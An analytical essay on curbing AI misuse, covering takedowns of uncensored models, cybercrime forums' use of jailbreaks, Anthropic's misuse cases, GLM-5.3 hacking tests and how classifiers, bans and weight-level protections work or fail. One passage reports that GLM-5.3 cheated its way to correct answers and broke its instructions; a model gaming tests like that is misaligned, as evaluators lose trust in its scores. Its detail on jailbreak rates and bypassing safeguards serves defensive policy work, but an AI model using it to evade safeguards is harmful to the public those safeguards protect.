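In a larger removal, the profile of the second-biggest redistributor in 10a Labs' data disappeared from Hugging Face some time after March 2026, along with all its models. These included 936 compressed copies of uncensored models, or 11 percent of the total. 10a Labs treats this as a takedown, though it doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the profile and models. It argues from this case that takedowns don't work, because the 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem".

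10a Labs has not published a recount to support this. The claim is probably true of the popular models, because the redistributor had worked from altered models in other people's accounts, and those models did not disappear when its account did. The removal lowered the average number of compressed copies per altered model only from 2.4 to 2.1. But some of the 936 may have been the only versions that would run on a laptop. Finding out how many would require checking whether each one's altered model is still online and whether another account has compressed it.

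The loss was probably smaller than the number of files suggests. In Sokhansanj's data from the previous September, this account ranked second by number of models but only about 25th by downloads, with less than 3 percent of the total. A host that wants to reduce use should consider downloads when deciding which accounts to examine first.

### Would it work to target redistributors and registries?

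10a Labs calls redistributors the narrowest point in the supply chain, and there is a good case for acting against them. More than a thousand accounts alter models, most of them only once, so a host could not realistically pursue them all. It could quickly deal with the three largest redistributors, and doing so would have removed 4,205 of the 8,164 compressed copies. The largest account alone had more than a fifth of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data.

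However, the remaining 3,959 copies would still have averaged 1.1 per altered model. Redistributors are also easy to replace. Compressing a model takes much less skill than altering one used to, and Hugging Face offers a service that does it. At least 1,011 accounts had already published compressed copies of uncensored models, so the large redistributors mainly save other people time.

There is some evidence that when one redistributor cuts back, others take over. The redistributor with the second-most downloads in Sokhansanj's data had become much less active by 2025. But the number of new uncensored models each month, most of them compressed copies, had grown from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. This shows that the supply of these models does not depend on one person. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a host banned several redistributors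 at once and kept deleting their successors, as Reddit did with replacements for r/fatpeoplehate.

Banning whole accounts would also remove many ordinary models. The third-largest redistributor had converted more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted only 364 as uncensored. For that account, a host would do better to delete the uncensored files individually, although it could then no longer remove many copies with one decision.

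Registries may be a better target, because many developers get their models from them. 10a Labs found that 43 percent of the applications on GitHub mention one particular registry in their instructions, while 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use a single family of uncensored models, largely because that registry offers it by default. If the registry's operator dropped the family, anyone installing one of these applications for the first time would get an error until its developer chose another model, but existing users would notice no change.

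10a Labs also argues that the registry drove the growth in applications. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, when the registry was maturing and several months before the automated tool increased the supply of altered models, which suggests that extra supply was not the cause. But coding assistants were making all software easier to write in the same period, and 10a Labs does not compare these applications with others that use AI, so the registry could have contributed much less than the timing implies.

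A developer who can build an application can also change where it gets its model, so removing a model family from a registry might delay most developers by an hour. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention Telegram, where people can use an uncensored model by messaging a chatbot, without installing anything. But these users depend on someone else to keep the service running, and some would lose it if the developer had lost interest by the time the model was removed.

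Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument that hosts have no reason to remove files that are already in circulation. They compare the situation to online piracy and cite research that found an 11 to 14 percent increase in legal sales after search engines removed links to pirated material. Décary-Hétu, however, found that police operations against the groups that release pirated files had no significant effect on the supply. The two findings are compatible because some people stopped looking for pirated films even though the films remained just as plentiful.

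Film piracy is a favourable comparison for removal because film pirates have a good legal substitute. Someone who downloads an uncensored model out of curiosity, or because an ordinary chatbot keeps refusing innocent questions, can settle for the ordinary chatbot, but someone who wants help with ransomware can't, and so has more reason to keep searching. Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the result to everyone.

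Removal probably has the best chance of working on very large models in the first days after release. Few people can store or run one, so fewer private copies exist and a re-upload takes more effort. These are also the models most capable of helping with serious crimes. The advantage shrinks as redistributors publish compressed versions. A criminal group that can afford to run a very large model could probably also pay someone to uncensor the original. Surviving copies matter less over time, since a 2024 model falls further behind with each new release.

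## How much do forums add to what a misuser can do?

Closing a forum reduces what misusers can do only if the forum gave them something they lacked and could not easily get elsewhere. Its contribution is its advantage over the next best source. Suppose a beginner using a forum needs 10 hours to get an AI model to help with a fraud, and would need 14 hours using only videos and chat channels. Even if the forum taught this person everything they know, closing it would add only four hours for the next beginner.

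A forum can supply at least five things.

| What the forum supplies | Who is likely to lack it | Where else people can get it |
|---|---|---|
| A technique, such as a working jailbreak | Newcomers | Websites, chat channels, software that writes jailbreaks |
| Help in using the technique | Newcomers, especially those who can't program | Videos, friends, AI models themselves |
| Contacts, such as partners and suppliers | People new to crime | Telegram, private groups |
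| Motivation, including status and a sense that the activity is normal | Curious people who have not yet done anything | Other online communities |
| A market for the proceeds, such as stolen data | Thieves who cannot use what they steal | Telegram shops, ransom demands to the victim |

Only the first two concern AI directly. Criminals needed partners, encouragement and buyers long before chatbots existed, so a hacking forum could help them commit many more crimes while adding almost nothing to what they can get from a model.

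### Three years of forum threads

The best evidence on what forum users get from AI comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas's *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026). They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025. A single matching post was enough to include a whole thread, so many of these threads have little to do with AI.

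Software then sorted the threads into 122 topics by similarity of meaning. Eleven topics were about AI, and none of them had more than 100 threads in any month. However, the software left 44 percent of the threads in six forum sections devoted to AI without a topic, so the topic counts are a better guide to trends than to the amount of discussion.

Two researchers also read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread across the topics, and an AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to discuss AI-assisted coding. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions. The AI-picked threads were longer and more relevant, but Hughes and colleagues warn that those threads alone would have been badly misleading, because the random threads showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

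Until late 2024, most major forums carried developers' advertisements for chatbots supposedly built for crime. Discussion of these products had been falling since early that year, and even at its height was mostly requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used the chatbots to learn or to build working tools.

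Users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead. They had some early success, but after late 2024 they complained that methods were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some went back to old jailbreaks for open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider could patch them. They found those models slower and much less useful.

These users couldn't find enough jailbreaks even with access to forums, although forums should be more valuable when jailbreaks are short-lived. A takedown would have removed a source that already wasn't meeting their needs. Hughes and colleagues also summarise a smaller study of 160 threads by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, which likewise found many attempts to jailbreak mainstream tools and very little successful use of custom criminal ones.

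### Why beginners gained so little

A beginner in cybercrime rarely has to write code, since forums are full of ready-made scripts, templates and attack tools. Beginners therefore have little reason to use a mediocre script from an AI model when a working one is free. Forum members who could program saved time with AI, mostly on ordinary software. Those who couldn't program had trouble finding the errors in the output, or even asking the model to fix them. When one member posted a tutorial on using AI to hide malware from antivirus software, another replied that such work would make a security analyst's job easy.

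Hughes and colleagues argue that new forum members value belonging to a hacking community as much as the knowledge they find there, and that long threads about criminal AI were mostly a shared pastime. A chatbot cannot replace that company, and members complained when others posted AI-written replies. If this is right, forums supply motivation and contacts more than technique, and a takedown would affect beginners mainly by interrupting how they become involved in crime.

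AI was more useful for spam websites, fake social media accounts, romance scams and harassment. In 2023 one member was selling fake nude images of women for a dollar each. The buyers presumably could not make the images themselves, so the forum did supply something they lacked. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time as a rough measure of how well AI companies' safeguards work. Prices could also help measure the effect of a takedown. If a forum closed and the price elsewhere stayed at a dollar, buyers probably lost very little.

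### Does silence mean that a tool failed?

Hughes and colleagues base much of their inference on what they did not find. They argue that if AI had given criminals large gains, forum members would have boasted about them, written guides and sold AI-based tools, as they have with earlier innovations. Sellers certainly had a reason to advertise success.

This inference is reasonable, but a good mainstream product can leave forums with nothing to sell. When members asked for a bot that could browse online marketplaces like a human, others told them to use a legitimate company's AI agent. Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily, which the researchers took as a sign that the method had worked and people no longer needed advice. They read a similar decline in talk of custom criminal AI as a sign of failure. Both readings may be correct, because the article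 writers described results while users of criminal chatbots mostly did not, but a count of posts could not have distinguished success from failure.

CrimeBB also covers only forums that anyone can join, not invitation-only groups, and some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram. The study therefore provides better evidence about the people who would be easiest to reach by closing a public forum than about those who do the most damage.

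### What changed in the first half of 2026

The researchers later extended their data to July 10, 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The extra seven months added 77,395 threads, compared with 97,895 in the previous three years. Members may have been talking much more about AI, or the collection may have grown to include more forums.

From January, members used Claude widely for coding, as programmers elsewhere did. Most used it for the ordinary software an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful, and others finished a project with AI and then found that nobody would pay for it. Jailbreaking remained a major subject, but the methods had become more elaborate. Members also began to buy and sell "skills", which are packaged instructions that prepare an AI agent for a particular job.

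Fake offers of cheap Claude access also became more common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller that sent customers' requests to a different company's model and used its own software to steal their passwords. A forum can therefore leave a beginner worse off.

The 2026 findings rest on less evidence than the earlier ones. An AI model picked 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, or 95 percent, compared with 81 percent in the first sample. The researchers say that threads chosen this way overstate the importance of AI coding. The finding that beginners still struggled is probably more reliable, because a sample weighted towards people using AI to code should have included more success stories if there were many.

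### The cases that Anthropic catches

Anthropic reaches a very different conclusion in its September 2026 report, arguing that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used AI agents to do nearly all the work of stealing login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security software could detect its malware, and rebuild the malware until the software could not detect it.

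The report also gives some idea of what such attackers might want from a forum.

| Attacker | Where the AI access came from | What happened to the proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking activist | Keys that other customers had exposed in public software | Used in a tool for exposing people's private details |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Their own accounts, then keys stolen from victims | Ransom demands, and a Telegram shop for stolen card data |
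| A Russian-speaking thief | Own keys, then a victim's | Sought $1.5–2.5 million from a victim or from buyers on dark web forums |
| A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | Kept for spying and further attacks |

Forums appear only in the third row, as a place to sell stolen data. That would fit the idea that skilled criminals use forums more for business than for AI techniques. However, Anthropic can see what people do with Claude but not where they learned to do it, and any of these attackers might have spent years on forums beforehand.

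Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical misuse. Its broader dataset contains 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 percent had used AI for malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Even this dataset leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch. It also cannot show what share of attempts succeeded, because Anthropic can ban people for attempts that fail.

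Anthropic concludes from its analysis of the 832 accounts that technical skill no longer separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. They now differ in orchestration, meaning how well they get AI agents and tools to work together on an operation. This is closer to Hughes and colleagues' view than it first appears, because orchestration is also a skill, one that the frustrated beginners on the forums evidently lacked.

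The two sources do disagree about beginners. Anthropic said in August 2025 that AI was lowering the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave a similar warning in June 2026, according to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Case studies cannot settle the question because they show what an attacker did with AI, not what the same person could have done without it. For example, two members of the Changsha group were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

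### What GLM-5.3 can do in a laboratory

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026) sets out the main results in *Open weights, no brakes*.

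| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete attack on a known weakness in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Take full control of an open-source program | 4 of 100 tasks | 6 of 100 tasks |

The gaps between the two models are small enough to be due to chance. In the second test, GLM-5.3's predecessor and the hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. GLM-5.3's four successes are not many, but they suggest that it can do something the two older models could not.

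A 12 percent success rate understates the threat, because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in ten would be

**1 − (360/410)^10 ≈ 0.73**

Real attempts are not independent, since the model probably succeeds repeatedly on some weaknesses and never on others. The targets also existed only for the test and ran in isolation, so the model did not have to get past people defending them.

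In another trial, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown weaknesses and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher was an expert who knew which target to choose and could recognise a real result, and a beginner who spent the same time might have got nothing.

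GLM-5.3's safeguards are easy to bypass. Fasano and colleagues did so 64 to 100 percent of the time using simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards altogether at about $1,200, which is a lot for a curious teenager but almost nothing for a criminal group. In the test that Stokel-Walker reported, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

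Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but other testers also found the model capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks. Irregular also found it breaking its instructions, so testers need to check how it reached a good score.

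### What is left for a forum to teach

Forums are becoming less important as a source of technique because people who use open-weight models need less help. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), members of Russian-language forums were discussing in June 2026 how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, and some had got the model itself to explain how. Other members may hear about this on a forum, but they could also just ask the model.

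Jailbreaks for hosted models are useful to the extent that those models are better than open-weight ones, and that lead can be short. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. If that gap is typical, someone who lost their only source of jailbreaks for a hosted model when a forum shut down could get similar help from an open-weight model about four months after the hosted model's release, provided they could run it or pay someone else to.

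So far there is little sign that this has led to a wave of attacks. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, summarises the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. This is evidence against the idea that a dangerous open-weight model causes immediate disaster, but we can infer little from it about slower or quieter misuse. Anthropic could describe the attackers it identified in detail because they used its computers. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no such record, so investigators may never learn which model wrote an attack.

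### How the forum and company evidence fit together

The three sources of evidence cover different people. The forum study covers typical users of public sites, Anthropic's reports describe the most striking cases among those it catches, and the GLM-5.3 laboratory tests show what experts with enough computing power can get from a model. AI could therefore have made a few groups much more dangerous while leaving most forum members about as capable as they were.

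Rarity alone probably does not explain why the forum researchers missed people like the attackers in Anthropic's cases. One researcher read more than 20,000 discussions. If even one in 5,000 had contained a credible account of a serious AI-assisted attack, a random sample of that size would have had about a 98 percent chance of including at least one. More likely, successful attackers keep quiet or work in private groups. Timing partly explains the difference with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released after the forum data ended, but Anthropic's cases overlap with the 2026 sample.

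A controlled experiment would be a better test of what forums add. Researchers could give beginners a harmless practice target and assign them at random to one of four groups: AI and a forum, AI only, a forum only, or neither. Everyone would keep access to search engines, videos and other ordinary sources, so that the forum had to compete with its real alternatives. The forum's contribution for people with AI would be

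**success rate with AI and a forum − success rate with AI only**

About 100 people per group would usually be enough to detect a forum raising success from 30 to 50 percent, but detecting a rise from 30 to 36 percent would take about 1,000 per group. An experiment like this could measure the effect of the techniques and help a forum provides, but not the effect of the motivation, contacts or market it provides, because volunteers already have a task and have nothing to sell.

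### Who would notice if a forum closed?

Beginners would lose the most if forums were disrupted. They depend on a forum for advice, company and reassurance, and many don't know where else to look. People who sell stolen data or need partners would lose time, and perhaps their reputations. A skilled programmer could continue with almost any capable model. Groups with money and staff, such as the Russian espionage group, would hardly be affected, since they build their own tools.

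Suppose a forum has 900 beginners and 100 skilled members, and each skilled member does 50 times as much harm as a beginner. Suppose also that closing the forum makes 40 percent of the beginners give up but only 2 percent of the skilled members.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active misusers | 1,000 | 638 | −36% |
| Harm, where one beginner does 1 unit | 5,900 | 5,440 | −8% |

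The number of misusers falls by more than a third, but harm falls by only about a twelfth. Discouraging beginners would help more with crimes they can commit by themselves, such as harassing a classmate with fake nude images, because beginners may do much of the harm in those cases.

The table also leaves out a possible long-term benefit of closing forums. Some skilled criminals started out as beginners on a forum, so driving beginners away could reduce the number of skilled ones several years later. The British warnings about booters seem to have worked by reaching people while they were still beginners. Studies of takedowns have not followed beginners for long enough to show whether closing forums has this effect.

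## Which measures do change what a misuser can do?

Closing a forum removes a source of jailbreaks but doesn't change the AI model, so anyone who finds another source can still misuse it. Other measures change the model, limit who can use it, or strengthen whatever a misuser wants to attack. Most of these measures work far better for hosted models than for open-weight ones.

### How classifiers guard a hosted model

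Because jailbreaks can get around refusal training, several providers add classifiers, separate AI systems that block a conversation if it looks harmful. An input classifier checks the user's request, while an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. A jailbreak then has to get past the classifiers as well as the model's refusal training.

Anthropic's version, constitutional classifiers, dates from 2025. The company writes a set of rules, called a constitution, about which content to allow, generates example conversations from the rules, and trains the classifiers on these conversations. The first system covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the system raised computing costs by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real requests.

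Separate input and output classifiers each process only half of a conversation. The researchers, all at Anthropic, replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request. It needed 50 percent more compute, so they later added a first check that needs much less. In the final design, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already calculates as it writes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of conversations to the full classifier, and the two scores together determined whether to block.

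Paid testers tried to break each version.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
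| Linear probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

(A jailbreak counts as high-risk here if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about such weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.)

The final system withstood about 1,700 hours of testing. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and no tester found one that worked on all eight questions. It is less certain that this system is harder to break than the earlier ones, because the rates depend on so few successes. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be

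**e^−3.7 × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12**

Luck could therefore explain the improvement. Experts outside the paid programme also broke the third system with universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a subject, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The reduction in computing power is much clearer, and it matters because providers are more likely to run a safeguard on all their traffic if it uses little computing power.

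A jailbreak that gets past a classifier can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested the model on hard science questions using two jailbreaks similar to those that had got past the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other.

### Better safeguards make forums less useful

Davies's finding that the expert time needed for a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours came from work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the ten-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour one required the testers to invent a new jailbreak. A misuser could have found everything needed against the first model on a forum, but against the second would have needed the skill to go beyond public techniques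 or a contact willing to share a private one.

Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. UK AISI's report, which covers models released up to October 2025, found much weaker protection in other subjects and in some other companies' models. More capable models were not noticeably safer. Capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and the institute attributes the rest mostly to how much effort each company makes.

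The cost of jailbreaking a model can vary widely between companies. In a July 2026 comparison, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its software would spend to find a universal jailbreak (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for hacking requests alone, and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

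The dollar figures are best read as a ranking, because ordinary misusers do not have FAR.AI's software, skilled ones could outperform it, and FAR.AI left some known attacks out of the test. But FAR.AI built some of the successful attacks from material that anyone could find on public forums and code sites in about fifteen minutes. The weaknesses they exploited were still open in July 2026, even though other companies already had defences against them. Fixing the model would have made that material useless to everybody, while closing the forums would have hidden some of it from newcomers.

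A misuser who can't get past Fable 5 will probably try Grok, which the jailbreak seller Kriminal already used as its main model. Strong safeguards on one model therefore reduce what a misuser can do only by the difference in capability between that model and the most capable one with weak safeguards.

### Wrongly refused requests

The final system in the table refuses 0.05 percent of real requests, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the original system's 0.38 percent, but in their own tests the older pair of classifiers already had a rate of 0.073 percent, so most of the drop came before the new design.

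Almost all of these refusals are probably mistakes. Suppose one request in 100,000 is for help with such a weapon. A million requests would then include 10 harmful ones, and the system would block 500. Even if it caught all 10, 98 percent of the people it blocked would be innocent. They lose little if the model declines to answer, but a provider that closed accounts after a single flag would mostly punish innocent people.

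The burden on legitimate users is much heavier when a provider has to block a whole field. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced this rerouting by about 85 percent in tests, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer everyday questions about health and education. Questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research, though they can apply for a programme that gives verified life scientists other models with looser biology safeguards.

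Hacking has the same difficulty, because defenders have to find the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before GPT-6 Astra's release that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

### Patching, account bans and identity checks

When a provider learns of a new jailbreak, its staff reproduce it, then change the model or a classifier and test the jailbreak again. Providers also look for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, equivalent to running one A100 chip for 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For Astra, the company retested every jailbreak from earlier rounds so that the new model would not bring back an old weakness, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

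Fast patching shortens the time each prompt works. In the earlier invented example, this reduced the number of working prompts as much as an equal cut in supply. But a provider can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about. Researchers report some, and the provider can find others by examining stored conversations. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, a policy customers dislike.

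Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. A misuser can keep trying, though, and refusals alone do nothing to stop that. Account bans do, because each failed attempt is a chance for the provider to notice. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 8.5 percent chance of working and that each failure leads to a ban with a probability of 20 percent. (The second figure is invented.) The chance of success before a ban is

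**0.085 ÷ (0.085 + 0.915 × 0.2) ≈ 0.32**

| Chance that an attempt works | Accounts the misuser can use | Chance of success before the last ban |
|---|---|---|
| 41% (the older model) | 1 | 78% |
| 8.5% (Astra) | 1 | 32% |
| 8.5% (Astra) | 5 | 85% |

A misuser with five accounts has a better chance against the new model than a misuser with one account had against the old model. Many misusers could afford five accounts, since stolen or resold keys sell for as little as $4. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many banned users come back.

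Identity checks are meant to make it harder to replace a banned account, since the banned person would need someone else's documents as well as another email address. They do not help when the misuser has stolen an account, because its real owner has already passed the check. The Storm-2139 group got into Microsoft's service this way. Identity checks also exclude people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons not to show them.

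Providers can combine these measures so that wrongly suspecting a user does less harm. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of security questions from accounts it considers higher-risk but leaves those accounts open, so someone it misjudges loses only part of the service.

The strictest approach is to give the most dangerous abilities only to people the provider has chosen. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive work. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. Restricting access gives the provider far fewer accounts to watch, but it also excludes defenders the provider has never heard of, such as volunteers who maintain small but widely used software. The case for it rests mostly on reasoning so far, because no one has measured how many attacks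 it has prevented.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department restricted access to both models. It sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring them, including to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

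The government acted after learning of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in law. It objected to withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak. The company argued that every provider's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

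Anthropic later tested whether the jailbreak had given users anything new. All eight other models it tried, including two from OpenAI and its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Fortune (2026) quoted the head of a cybersecurity company who had seen the Amazon research and said the work wasn't aimed at attacks.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which could not sell either model during the suspension. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published its order. The government's reasoning is therefore hard to judge. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, while its June 30 account also mentioned code demonstrating an attack. Still, Anthropic's objection is sound for a jailbreak that exposes only abilities weaker models also have. It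 would be much weaker if an equally narrow jailbreak exposed one ability no other model had.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale that makes this distinction. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find it

Closing a forum affects only the last of these. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably score low on the first.

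By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls that day, as DW also reported, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Unlike a forum takedown, withdrawing a hosted model stops even people who have saved a jailbreak from using it. When Fable 5 was withdrawn, everyone who knew the jailbreak lost the use of it almost at once, without anyone having to identify them, and there was no other copy of the model to move to. But anyone who wanted the demonstration in the Amazon report could get it from eight other models, while every legitimate customer lost Fable 5 for 19 days. The new classifier removed the actual problem while removing much less overall, though it took over two weeks to arrive.

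### What developers can do before they publish the weights

None of these safeguards works on an open-weight model that someone runs privately, so developers who want lasting protection have to build it into the weights or not release them.

One method is to filter dangerous material, such as detailed information about biological weapons, out of the training data before training begins. The model never learns that material, so even if someone later removes its refusals, it will be largely unable to help with tasks that require it.

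For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological hazards out of a model's training data, then tried to teach the model the missing material by fine-tuning. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, reports that the filtered model was over ten times more resistant to this than models protected by methods applied after training. It describes filtering as the hardest safeguard to remove at present.

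Filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights, but a user who already has a dangerous document can still paste it into the conversation. A filter can also miss harmful text or remove useful text, and checking whether it worked is slow and expensive because it means training a model. Bengio and colleagues say researchers do not yet know which abilities filtering works for. Biological weapons are a favourable case because the dangerous material is specialised and most users will never miss it. Filtering would probably do much less against hacking, which depends on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, or fraud, which requires little more than good writing.

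A second method, called unlearning, suppresses a dangerous ability after the model has acquired it. Ordinary unlearning is easy to reverse with a little more training, so researchers have tried to develop forms that resist tampering. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best of these last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers attack them. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and training a large model from scratch takes many thousands of steps.

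This is a low barrier, and unlike a safeguard on a hosted model, it has to keep out even the most capable attacker. If 999 people in 1,000 lack the skill to reverse the unlearning, but the remaining person does it and publishes the result, the other 999 can download that copy. The protection might still be useful against people who act alone, but the trade in uncensored models shows how readily people share them.

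Before releasing a model, developers could at least test how well such protection holds by trying to retrain it for harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues say that few developers do this, and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst a determined attacker could achieve.

A third option is a staged release, in which a developer first offers the model as a hosted service and publishes the weights later, once testers have examined it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below the best recent models at hacking. Eleven days is enough for a preliminary test, but it gives software makers hardly any time to prepare. The test also matters only if the developer would hold back the weights after a bad result.

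A developer can also decide never to publish a model's weights, which protects the public until someone else releases an equally capable open-weight model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It varies by subject, and Bengio and colleagues give a range of three to twelve months across all abilities.

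Developers have to apply all three methods before they release a model. If a developer later finds that its filter missed something, it can release a better version, but people who want the old one will keep it. One developer's precautions also don't protect against another developer's model. Misusers can already choose among thousands of uncensored models made without any of these protections, and these methods can at most stop the next, more capable generation from adding to them.

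### Making attacks harder to carry out

Some measures work no matter which model a misuser has or where the jailbreak came from, because they protect the target. Once a software company fixes a vulnerability, attackers can't use it against computers that have the update installed. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, which hinders even someone who has complete instructions from an AI model. Bengio and colleagues list both measures among their research priorities, and they treat society's resilience as a separate part of their agenda because attempts to prevent misuse have shown gaps.

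AI has made the first of these more urgent. The same researchers report that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. OpenAI considers GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at using them in real attacks. This favours defenders for now, but OpenAI expects the advantage may shrink.

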